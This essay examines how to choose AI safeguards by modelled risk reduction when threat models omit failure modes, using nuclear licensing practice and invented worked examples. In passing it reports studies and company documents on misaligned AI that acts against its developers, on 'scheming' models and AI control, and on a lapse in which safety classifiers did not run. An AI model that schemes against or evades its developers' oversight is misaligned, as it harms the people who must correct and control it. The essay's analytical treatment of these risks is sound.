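# Choosing AI safeguards by modelled risk reduction when the threat model is incomplete

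## How a safeguard screen works and where it can go wrong

Developers of advanced AI systems can make serious harm less likely or less severe in several ways. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who may use it, log its activity, and keep staff on call to respond to incidents. Any such step, technical or organisational, is a safeguard, or measure. Measures cost money, take staff time, and sometimes make the product worse, so a developer usually has more candidates than it can pay for. A regulator writing rules for a whole industry must also choose among measures, but the companies it regulates pay for them.

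One way to choose safeguards is to estimate how much each would reduce risk and drop those with little estimated effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists ranking risk-reduction efforts among the ordinary purposes of risk management, because it helps an organisation decide where to put its resources. But the estimates cover only the failures that somebody thought of and managed to quantify. A safeguard that mainly helps against other failures will score close to zero, and nobody can tell from the score whether it is useful there or useless everywhere.

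A threat model is a list of the ways an AI system could cause serious harm. An analyst turns it into a risk model by assigning probabilities and losses to the items on the list, and can then calculate expected harm. The modelled benefit of a measure is the amount by which expected harm falls when the analyst adds that measure to the risk model. A screen is a rule for dropping candidate measures before anyone studies them in full or adopts them. The screen discussed here is a simple cost-benefit test that drops any measure whose modelled benefit, in money, is less than its cost. Because screening is meant to save effort, analysts seldom reconsider a measure that fails.

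### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual formal account of what a risk model contains comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a table. Each row is a triplet made up of a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole table:

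R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row of the table is a category of scenarios. "Pipe break", in their example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count some harm twice. The nuclear industry fills in such a table using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which splits accidents into chains of events and multiplies the probabilities along each chain. An analyst of AI misuse might do the same, starting with the number of people who attempt an attack, then estimating the chance that each step works and the damage that a successful attack would cause.

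The expected loss is the sum, over all the rows, of each probability multiplied by its damage. A screen needs this single figure to compare with a cost. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to call risk "probability and consequence" rather than probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million both come to $10 million, but few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick favoured a curve that gives the probability of damage above each level, or better, a family of curves, because nobody knows exactly where the curve lies. They accepted that these can be reduced to a single number, but with "a great loss of information". A screen therefore discards information even if its list of scenarios is complete.

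That question does come up in their paper, as an objection that critics had made to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants. The critics argued that any analysis can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios. Their worry was about the scenarios that the analysts did not think of, and studying the others more carefully would not remove it.

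One of Kaplan and Garrick's two replies is that the risk analysis of any alternative to building reactors would be just as incomplete, so the limitation "in itself" cannot favour one option over another. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to reject reactors because the list of scenarios is unfinished, but it does not justify using an unfinished list to screen safeguards. A developer deciding whether to add a measure compares the harm expected with it and without it. Harm from unlisted scenarios cancels out of that comparison only if the measure does not affect it.

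Kaplan and Garrick's other reply is to add a row. Row N+1 is "other", which holds every scenario not already in the table and so makes the table logically complete. They concede that this looks like a logical trick, but think it is a little better than one because it turns the taunt "What about the things you have not thought of?" into a question about how probable those things are, which people can gather evidence on. TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still describes adding such a row as common practice.

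They propose using as evidence the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet, since anything that had happened would have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, then applies to this row as it would to any other. If unlisted scenarios occur at a constant rate φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT), so high values of φ become less credible as years pass without one.

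This works less well than it looks. The count in the "other" row is always zero because each surprise gets its own row as soon as it occurs, so the record of what remains stays clean however many surprises there have been. A long quiet record does make it unlikely that any single unlisted scenario is frequent, but it is poor evidence of how many rare ones are left, and T is short anyway for a newly built system. Besides a probability, the screen requires a damage figure for the row and a judgement of how far each candidate measure would reduce it.

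### Wrong numbers, wrong form and missing rows

Missing rows are only one of the ways in which a risk model can mislead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has guidance that sorts them out. In it, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, distinguish three gaps in analysts' knowledge:

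- Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers. How often does this kind of pump fail, and how often does an operator make this mistake? Many of the events are rare, so the data are thin.
- Model uncertainty concerns the form of the model, where experts have several ways to represent something and none is clearly right. Whether a given accident calls for one working pump or two is an example, and the answer changes the logic of the calculation as well as its inputs.
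- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model does not contain at all. Any way of causing harm that the risk model lacks is an omitted failure mode.

The distinction matters because the usual remedies address only uncertainty about a model's numbers and form. Analysts replace an uncertain number with a probability distribution and carry that through the calculation. When the form is uncertain, they run the rival versions to see whether the decision changes. Neither method adds a missing harm to the model, so that harm counts as zero in every run, even if analysts vary every input over its whole plausible range. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) make this complaint about spaceflight in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Decision-makers there routinely receive the probability of losing a crew with an uncertainty range that reflects only doubts about the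 basic events in the model, which gives the false impression that the analysis has dealt with uncertainty as a whole.

Drouin and colleagues give several reasons why analysts knowingly leave things out of a reactor model. There may be no accepted method for modelling them, as with the effects of ageing or of how a plant's organisation is run. The subject may be outside the study's scope, as earthquakes are for a plant that has no seismic assessment. Or the analysts may believe the contribution to risk is negligible and their time is better spent on other things. They often leave out fires started by earthquakes for this last reason.

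Sabotage is a large risk that can be left out of a model because there is no method for measuring it. According to *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), the NRC excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from the safety goals it adopted in the mid-1980s, on the ground that there was no basis for measuring those risks. It covered them with fixed requirements instead. If the NRC had judged physical security by its modelled benefit against those goals, that benefit would have been zero.

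AI developers also limit what their threat models cover. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a threat model for AI systems that misuse their access inside powerful organisations. It stated that this threat model did not cover "honest mistakes" or intentional misuse by people. That limit is reasonable because Anthropic treats some kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, under a separate threat model. But a screen with a similar limit can undervalue safeguards, because a measure that helps a little against several threats will look weak if someone scores it against only one of them.

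When an omission is known, an analyst can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which means assuming a pessimistic value for the missing item and checking whether it would matter. Neither is possible for failure modes that nobody has recognised. For those, Drouin and colleagues rely on defence in depth (several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure or mistaken assumption leads to disaster), safety margins, and monitoring of performance in practice.

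An omission stops being unrecognised once someone describes it, so the closest possible examples are omissions that reviewers have recently pointed out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up well before full automation, which could itself add to the threat.

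A different sort of gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. A risk model that assumes a filter covers all traffic leaves out that failure and overstates how much the filter reduces risk.

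Which threats an organisation knows about depends partly on how hard it looks. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their AI systems. Their threat models therefore omit some misuses that a more careful search would find, and a screen based on such a model will not account for them.

### What the screen leaves out of the sum

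Completeness uncertainty enters the screen through a single term, which a little algebra brings out. Let L_M be the expected yearly loss from the failure modes in the risk model, and L_O the expected yearly loss from the omitted ones. As the rows of the table do not overlap, total expected loss is L_M + L_O. A measure costs C a year and cuts the two losses by the fractions m and o respectively. The screen drops the measure if

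m·L_M < C

but on the same reasoning about costs and benefits the measure ought to go only if

m·L_M + o·L_O < C.

The two rules differ by o·L_O, the harm that the measure would avert outside the model. The screen wrongly drops a measure when m·L_M is less than C but m·L_M + o·L_O is greater than C. If the omitted risk is tiny, any mistake is negligible. If the measure has no effect on the omitted risk, the screen makes no mistake, however large that risk is. People overlook this when they argue that a measure should be kept simply because the model is incomplete.

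For a measure that fails the screen, and for which o is greater than zero, one can ask how much omitted risk there would have to be for the measure to pay after all. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even omitted risk:

L_O = (C − m·L_M) / o

Analysts can estimate how much risk a model has missed, but not precisely. It is easier, and sometimes easy, to judge whether the missed risk exceeds a stated figure.

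Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) works through, is a practical example of the split between modelled and omitted harm. The report considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It lists eight pathways to such harm and has separate terms for harm through those pathways, harm through any others, and harm from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Harm through the eight pathways corresponds to L_M, and harm through other pathways belongs in L_O. Anthropic argues that harm through other pathways is low. The post interprets this argument as the company having tried its best to think of pathways and these being the ones it came up with, and finds it unsatisfying. An honest search is some evidence that L_O is small, but it doesn't limit how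 much harm could come through pathways the search missed.

The fraction o can also be negative, because a safeguard can make things worse in ways that the model leaves out. For example, a complete log of what users type is a target for theft, and an automatic shutdown can trigger at the wrong moment. The screen then errs in the opposite direction by keeping a safeguard that it should have dropped, so the model's incompleteness is not by itself an argument for more safeguards.

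### Three invented measures

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves. A developer puts its expected yearly loss from modelled failures at $100 million and has three candidate measures, each of which it considers as the only addition. (They go by A, B and D, as C already stands for cost.)

Measure A is a classifier, a program that reads requests and blocks those that look like one kind of misuse. Suppose this misuse accounts for $40 million of the modelled loss and the classifier would stop three quarters of it. It then averts $30 million, so m is 30%. It does not reduce any other losses, so o is zero.

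Measure B combines broad logging with an incident response team. It does little against the listed threats, most of which the developer already guards against by other means. It is useful because it lets staff notice and contain trouble whose cause they did not foresee. In the example, it is assumed to prevent 20% of the loss from unlisted threats.

Measure D is a second review form that asks staff for the same information as the first. It achieves next to nothing anywhere.

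| Measure | Yearly cost (C) | Cut in modelled loss (m) | Cut in omitted loss (o) | Modelled benefit | Result of the screen | Break-even omitted risk | Break-even as a share of all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse classifier | $10m | 30% | 0 | $30m | Keep | Not needed | Not needed |
| B: logging and incident response | $8m | 4% | 20% | $4m | Drop | $20m | One sixth |
| D: redundant review form | $5m | 1% | 1% | $1m | Drop | $400m | Four fifths |

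The screen keeps A and drops B and D, each of which costs $4 million a year more than its modelled benefit. B and D differ in how much risk would have to be missing from the model to make up that $4 million. For B, the omitted risk would have to be $20 million, or one sixth of a total of $120 million. For D, it would have to be $400 million, or four fifths of a total of $500 million. Everett and Dezfuli make this sort of comparison using a completeness factor, defined as the share of a system's total failure probability that the analysis has identified. If we apply the same idea to losses, B is worth its cost once the model includes less than five sixths of the expected loss, and D once it includes less than one fifth.

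Dropping B by mistake could cost more than keeping it by mistake. If the model omits no risk, keeping B wastes $4 million a year. If the omitted risk is $50 million, B averts $4 million inside the model and $10 million outside it, so dropping it loses a net $6 million a year. With the same omitted risk, D still isn't worth buying, because it averts $1.5 million and costs $5 million.

Much depends on the 20%, which is a guess about how a measure performs in events that nobody has described. If it were 5%, B's break-even would rise to $80 million, or 44% of all risk, and the case for B would be much harder to make. B's result is also uncertain for reasons unrelated to the threat model's completeness. B would pass the screen outright if m were 8% instead of 4%, and sparse data could easily produce an error of that size. Sensitivity analysis would reveal this. D would pass only if its m were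 five times the estimate.

A negative o changes the verdict on A. Suppose the classifier also makes omitted harms 5% worse, perhaps because staff who trust it stop looking for them. The formula then gives (10 − 30)/(−0.05), or $400 million. This figure is now a maximum rather than a minimum, so A is worth its cost only if the omitted risk is below it.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about B. One view is that a developer should drop every measure with little modelled benefit, including B, because money is short and advocates of any measure can claim that it protects against unknown failures. Another is that the developer should keep certain basic protections however small their modelled benefit, because they exist for cases in which the model is wrong. On this view, logging and incident response could reasonably count as basic protections, but a duplicate form could not.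 A third view is that the developer should keep using the model but correct the screen for what it omits, which requires at least a rough estimate of o·L_O.

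## The case for dropping measures with little modelled benefit

In the invented example, Measure B, logging with an incident response team, cost $8 million a year and averted only $4 million of modelled harm. Someone who wants to drop it can admit that the risk model is incomplete and still argue that the $8 million would do more good elsewhere, and that an unspecified benefit is no reason to spend it.

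### What else the money could buy

There is some evidence from American public health that safety money is often poorly allocated. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early death and converted the results to net cost per year of life saved. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for those that reduce injuries and $2.8 million for those that control toxins. At these medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 through medicine. According to an article from the NCPA, an American think tank, controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants costs $2.8 million a year and saves at most one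 life a decade, which works out at $5.4 million per year of life.

Like an incomplete risk model, these ratios leave out some benefits. They count only years of life, so they omit the value of a toxin rule that prevents nonfatal illness or keeps a river clean. But the median toxin rule would match the median medical intervention only if its uncounted benefits were about 146 times its counted ones. Some rules may have uncounted benefits that large, but it is hard to believe that most do.

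A more awkward problem is that the money saved by dropping one measure does not automatically go to a better one. A phosphorus plant that stops filtering its emissions does not pay for anyone's medicine. An AI developer with a single safety budget is closer to the ideal case, because the same managers can move staff and money from one safeguard to another.

A fixed budget raises the amount of omitted risk needed to justify B. Suppose the developer has $18 million, spends $10 million on classifier A, and can spend the remaining $8 million on either B or a second classifier, E. E averts $24 million of modelled harm but does not reduce omitted risk. Considered alone in the earlier example, B was worth its cost once the omitted risk passed $20 million. To beat E, B must avert more than $24 million in total. It averts $4 million of modelled harm, so it must also avert more than $20 million of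 omitted harm. If B prevents 20% of omitted losses, the omitted risk must exceed $100 million, or half of all risk. If the developer could afford both, the threshold would return to $20 million, so this argument depends on the budget being too small for both.

### A claim that fits every measure

Any safeguard might help against something unforeseen. Even D, the redundant review form, might help, since a staff member filling it in could notice something odd. That possibility therefore does not help rank the candidates, and a developer who adopted safeguards because of it would have no reason to stop adding them.

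*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) gives an example of engineers being cautious without ranking risks. Apostolakis, an engineering professor at MIT, served on the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety. Engineers had used a traditional qualitative method to identify 313 failure scenarios for the space shuttle's auxiliary power units and, applying deliberately cautious criteria, had put 106 of them on a list of critical items. An early probabilistic assessment then attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios. Two of those were not on the critical list, and 88 of the listed items contributed little to the modelled risk, though the model may have had gaps of its own.

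Some safeguards are more general than others, and sometimes one can explain why, as with B and D. A defender of the screen can answer that whoever understands the mechanism should estimate its effect, put the estimate in the model and compare the measure with the others. This seems fair when the estimate has some basis. B's 20% had none, and if a developer accepts guesses of that kind, every advocate will supply one. So the argument works well against the bare claim that a measure might help, but less well against a measure with a good explanation and no reliable number.

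### Precaution has risks on both sides

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against a possible harm even when the evidence for it is weak. He argued that regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so the principle forbids both. A regulator who holds back a new drug to look for side effects protects some patients and leaves others untreated. In Sunstein's view, people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. AI safeguards carry risks too. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some vaccine researchers, and in other industries added safety devices have themselves caused accidents.

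However, the risks on both sides may not be equally large. A filter that annoys a few researchers may still be worth having if it slightly lowers the chance of a pandemic. Sunstein accepts something like this, since the same book allows for special precautions against catastrophes whose probability regulators cannot estimate. His argument still implies that a developer who credits a safeguard with benefits outside the model must, for consistency, look for harms outside it too.

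The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that wealth makes people safer, so costly rules with little effect can do harm by making people poorer. He also argued that societies learn what is dangerous largely by trial and error, so they learn less if they forbid every trial that nobody has proved safe.

But Wildavsky's argument is hard to use in favour of dropping B. He distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which is the capacity to cope with them after they appear. Where dangers are hard to predict, he thought resilience was the better investment. Classifier A is an example of anticipation, while B, an incident response team, is close to a textbook case of resilience. His argument counts against piling up preventive rules for imagined threats, but it gives some support to measures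 like B, which a screen tends to drop.

### A model that others can check

People who decide by judgement alone also leave things out, and they leave no list for anyone to inspect. Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to Apostolakis, nuclear safety experts believed that severe damage to a reactor core was extremely rare and would be catastrophic. The study estimated that such damage would occur once in every 10,000 to 100,000 years of reactor operation, much more often than they had expected, and showed that the consequences would not always be catastrophic. It also identified a path, missed by traditional analysis, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building. A written model also lets outsiders find its gaps. METR could point out the missing case in Anthropic's argument about automated research because Anthropic had published the argument.

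Apostolakis describes three phases in an industry's use of these models. At first its engineers are sceptical. Later they attend to "negative" insights, which reveal failures that nobody had identified before. Eventually they attend to "positive" ones, which show that some existing requirements add nothing to safety, or too little to justify their cost. The American nuclear industry took about 25 years to reach the third phase, which he dates from NRC guidance issued in 1998. He regards dropping such requirements as a benefit of the method.

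Apostolakis insists, though, that the results are never the only basis for a decision, that independent experts must review them first, and that traditional safety requirements remain "largely intact". He also lists what the models of his day handled badly or not at all: human error during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and mistakes in design and manufacture. Software and safety culture are a large part of what could go wrong at an AI developer. He praises analysts for refusing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions, so a developer who cited him to justify dropping safeguards based on such rates would be misusing his work.

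Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors object that defences like this one depend on telling good risk assessments from bad ones, which is an obscure skill. For example, some old studies of the space shuttle put the chance of losing it as low as one in 100,000 flights, while a later assessment gave a range of one in 230 to one in 76. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57. Apostolakis reasonably says that the later assessment had the right order of magnitude, and he doubts that the old studies were rigorously peer reviewed. But a manager who had both estimates would have needed to know in advance which to trust.

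Judgement has the same problem, and the problem is worse because reviewers cannot check a hunch the way they can check the inputs to a bad model. Developers therefore have good reason to write their models down, but this does not settle whether they should use those models to eliminate measures.

### Safety per unit of usefulness

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to reduce risks from AI systems, applies the budget argument to AI in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In its model, safeguards make an AI system less useful, and the developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness. One way to measure the sacrifice is as an equivalent loss of speed, so a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20% would. The developer adopts the safeguards that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost, and stops when it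 reaches its limit. People who want more safety can then either invent better techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

The post describes two situations in which this makes sense. In the first, the "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under pressure to go ahead, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. In the second, "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risk, but people who do care have some leverage over the developer. For example, employees might threaten to quit, and the developer might concede changes up to a fixed total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that reduce risk most within that limit. The author found thinking this way a healthy discipline, since staff at AI companies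 often complain that safety researchers propose impractical measures.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to quiet its internal critics will choose whatever placates them with the fewest resources. If it needs the approval of outside assessors, it will work on what they can justify to their own audience. Legislators may require particular countermeasures, but they must choose these in advance and partly for ease of verification, and companies will lobby to change them. A legal ceiling on total risk would restore the incentive to choose efficiently, but the post's author doubts that governments will set one at the relevant level. The author expects companies to impose a risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic. In these situations,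 which the author considers plausibly the more important ones, the author advises weighing a safeguard's benefit against the political effort needed to get it adopted.

The case against B assumes that the $8 million will go to a better safeguard. If the company runs its logging system only because a regulator requires it, dropping the system may free the money for product development instead. Anyone who recommends the screen on grounds of efficiency should say where the savings will go.

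The results also depend on how safety is defined. Redwood works on AI control, meaning techniques to prevent catastrophe even if a model is working against its developer. In that work, it has measured safety by the chance of catastrophe given that the model is "scheming", or secretly pursuing its own goals. This definition is sensible for research on scheming but too narrow for screening all of a company's safeguards.

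### Cost-benefit analysis can justify large budgets

Dropping measures with little modelled benefit does not imply that the total budget should be small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses ordinary cost-benefit methods and reaches a very large figure. He starts from the $10 million at which American regulators generally value a statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk arises within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending works. Under most of the assumptions he tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

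Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the scenarios it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.

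The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the spending must reduce risk. GDP per head is about $86,000, so 1% of it for twenty years comes to $17,200 a person, ignoring interest. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.17 percentage points. If the original risk is 1%, the programme has to remove about a sixth of it.

Jones takes the overall risk as an input instead of listing the ways AI might kill people, so a missing scenario does not make his calculation incomplete. Without such a list, though, he cannot say which safeguards to buy. A developer could accept his budget and still drop B, though with that much money it would be harder to argue that B was crowding out something better. The developer is also unlikely to adopt his budget unprompted, since it would be paying for safeguards that benefit everyone. Jones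 calls the race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little.

Another approach is to start with the costs and ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to exceed them. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger do this in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in October 2025. They consider incidents ranging from industrial accidents, through disasters on the scale of the September 11 attacks, to human extinction.

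A hypothetical programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a $10 billion accident is worth its cost if the accident would otherwise happen at least once in five years. For a $1 trillion disaster, the threshold is once in 500 years. A response programme that halved the damage instead of the probability would have the same thresholds, and it might work even if nobody foresaw the cause. For the death of every American, valued at $10 million each, the threshold is about one chance in 1.7 million a year. Nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below that. Almost any programme would pass if its sponsors could assume that it halved the risk, so at these stakes the decision depends on evidence that the measure works at all.

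In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies the accounting to whole countries, which he thinks should compete for the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. He therefore recommends measures that do not depend on knowing the cause of trouble, such as limits on how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, and ways to run infrastructure without AI. He also warns that firms may underinvest in protection if they expect harm to spread from less careful neighbours. A cost-benefit analysis for a whole country can therefore support safeguards much like B, even where a single firm's analysis would not.

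The estimate of a safeguard's drawbacks is open to abuse as well. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear era. They justify this by claiming that rapid adoption of AI gives the United States an advantage over China, which the paper disputes. If a developer counts the loss of that advantage against every safeguard that slows it down, very few safeguards will pass, however complete the threat model is. An explicit calculation would at least let critics challenge the figure, provided the developer publishes it.

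## How US reactor licensing screens safety improvements

The American nuclear industry has used a published screen of this kind since the 1990s. A company that wants to extend a reactor's operating licence normally has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has considered ways to make severe accidents, those that badly damage the reactor core, less likely or less harmful. These measures, called severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs), include new equipment, changed procedures and extra training. The company compares the cost of each measure with the risk reduction estimated in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

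### The Limerick ruling

The NRC adopted this practice unwillingly. In the 1980s a public interest group, Limerick Ecology Action, opposed the licensing of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania and wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would limit the harm from a severe accident. The NRC had already reviewed severe accidents in its environmental statement for the plant, using a PRA. It had concluded that the risk was a small fraction of the risk people face from other sources, and that nothing about the site warranted considering alternatives.

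The NRC's licensing board turned the group away for not naming a "particular, cost-effective design alternative for a particular accident sequence". An appeal board rejected that reason but still excluded the subject, because the NRC had found in a policy statement that existing plants were safe enough. One commissioner dissented, citing the NRC's estimate of an even chance, within twenty years, of an accident at least as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

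In February 1989 a federal appeals court sided with the group on this issue (Third Circuit, 1989). The NRC had argued that once it found a plant adequately safe under the Atomic Energy Act, it did not need to consider further measures. The court held that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) imposes a separate duty to consider alternatives that would reduce environmental harm, and that a policy statement could not remove that duty. The NRC later summarised the ruling as finding that it had failed to consider a "reasonable set" of design alternatives.

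NEPA requires agencies to consider alternatives but not to adopt them. The alternatives in a SAMA analysis are additions to a plant that must already meet the NRC's fixed safety requirements, so the analysis cannot justify removing a containment building or an emergency cooling system. An AI developer who applied the same method to every safeguard, without fixed requirements, would rely on it far more heavily than the NRC does.

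### Putting a price on all the modelled risk

Applicants can follow a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, called *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis* (2005), which the NRC endorsed two years later. The template's method starts with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in three levels. The first estimates how often the core would be damaged, the second how much radioactive material would escape and when, and the third what the release would do to people and property, given the local population, weather and evacuation plans.

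Analysts then convert the results to money. In the institute's worked example, the public receives an average of 9 person-rem a year from severe accidents (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed). At $2,000 per person-rem, that comes to $18,000 a year. Economic damage outside the plant adds $21,000 a year. To find what twenty years of such losses are worth today, at a discount rate of 7%, analysts multiply the yearly figure by

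(1 − e^(−0.07 × 20)) / 0.07 ≈ 10.76

This gives $193,680 for public exposure, $225,960 for economic damage and $381 for workers' exposure. Cleanup and replacement electricity would cost billions after a single accident, but they add $20,440 because the example puts the chance of core damage at one in a million per year. The total is $440,461, which the institute doubles to $880,922 to allow for fires, earthquakes and other external events.

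That last figure is the maximum benefit, the value of a measure that would eliminate all modelled severe-accident risk for twenty years. It corresponds to L_M in the earlier notation, converted from a yearly loss to a lump sum and then doubled. No measure can have a higher modelled benefit, so any measure that costs more than this fails the screen. The figure also depends on conventions such as the discount rate. At 3%, which applicants are supposed to try as a check, the two off-site amounts would be about 40% larger.

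### The first screen

Applicants draw candidate improvements from the plant's PRA, from earlier studies of its weaknesses, and from standard industry lists for each of the two main American reactor types. In the PRA, they look for the failures that contribute most to risk. In one of the institute's examples, analysts ignore any failure that accounts for less than 0.5% of core damage frequency. In another, they review the 100 leading combinations of failures, which together account for 62% of that frequency. A gap in the PRA can therefore keep an improvement off the list before anyone has estimated its benefit. The standard lists partly offset this by adding ideas from other plants.

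Applicants then shorten the list in a first screen. They can drop a measure if it does not fit the plant's design, if the plant already has it in some form, or if they can combine it with another candidate. They can also drop measures that cost too much or have very little benefit.

Excessive cost means a measure would obviously cost more than the maximum benefit. One of the institute's examples is an extra diesel generator, whose cost was estimated at more than $20 million in an earlier application, for the Calvert Cliffs plant. Very low benefit means the measure improves a system that barely affects modelled risk. If making a plant's air compressors perfectly reliable would leave its modelled risk unchanged, there is no need to study a better compressor.

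Omitted risk matters much less when a measure is rejected for excessive cost than when it is rejected for very low benefit. Suppose the diesel generator cost $20 million at the plant in the worked example and would eliminate all risk, both modelled and omitted. The omitted risk would have to be more than 21 times the modelled risk to justify the cost. A measure with very low modelled benefit may be cheap, so a modest amount of omitted risk could justify it. When applicants reject a measure as too expensive, the institute tells them to consider cheaper substitutes, such as portable generators, but it doesn't suggest a similar reconsideration of measures with very low benefit.

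### Rerunning the model

For each remaining measure, analysts alter the PRA as though the measure were in place, recalculate the losses and subtract them from the original total. They usually assume the measure works perfectly. For instance, to assess a system that protects against large pipe breaks, they remove all large pipe breaks from the model, although no real system would prevent every one. They can use the same run for several measures aimed at the same problem.

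The NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance* gives the final comparison as

Net value = (APE + AOC + AOE + AOSC) − COE

The first four terms are the averted costs of public exposure, off-site property damage, workers' exposure and on-site losses, and COE is the cost of the measure. If the result is positive, the measure is "potentially cost beneficial". The cost estimates also tend to favour the measure, because they leave out items such as replacement electricity during installation.

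The Nuclear Energy Institute includes sample results, four of which appear below. They illustrate the format and do not describe one particular plant. The last column is the cost divided by the estimated benefit, which shows how many times larger the benefit would have to be to equal the cost.

| Measure | Cost | Estimated benefit | Benefit exceeds cost? | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one of two identical containment sump valves with a different type | $424,783 | $520,440 | Yes | None |
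| Add a second means of ventilating the diesel generator room | $1,000,000 | $470,000 | No | 2.1 times |
| Use the fire water system as a backup supply for containment sprays | $1,500,000 | $178,000 | No | 8.4 times |
| Install a filtered containment vent | $3,000,000 | $0 | No | No factor is enough |

The sump valve is meant to address the risk that two identical valves fail for the same reason. Analysts calculated its benefit by assuming it would eliminate all core damage caused by those valves failing. They assumed the spray backup would prevent every radioactive release outside the plant, but its calculated benefit was still far below its cost.

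### Fifty measures at one plant

A table that the NRC (2001) published for one plant's licence renewal gives an example. It covers 50 measures, which the analysts assessed with 19 runs of the model. The measures' numbers go up to 156, which suggests that the original list was about three times as long. The table gives the assumption behind each run and the outcome, but no dollar amounts.

Nine of the measures dealt with the loss of electricity from outside the plant. They ranged from burying power lines to protecting a gas turbine generator against tornadoes. The analysts assumed that each one would prevent the plant from ever losing outside power, yet all nine failed the screening. Four measures to improve battery power also failed, even though the analysts assumed the batteries would work perfectly for 24 hours.

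Another run concerned recirculation. After a large leak, emergency pumps first draw cooling water from a tank. When the tank runs low, operators must switch the pumps to water that has collected inside the containment building. One candidate would place more emphasis on making the switch in time, and another would automate it. The analysts assessed both by assuming that operators never got the switch wrong, so both had the same modelled benefit. The first was the only one of the 50 candidates to pass. The automatic system failed, presumably because it cost more.

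Such generous assumptions make the failures convincing within the model. If tornado protection for a single generator isn't worth its cost even when credited with preventing every loss of outside power, a more careful estimate of its modelled benefit won't change the result. But the assumptions are generous only about a measure's effect on modelled losses (m) and add nothing for its effect on omitted ones (o).

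### What the allowances cover

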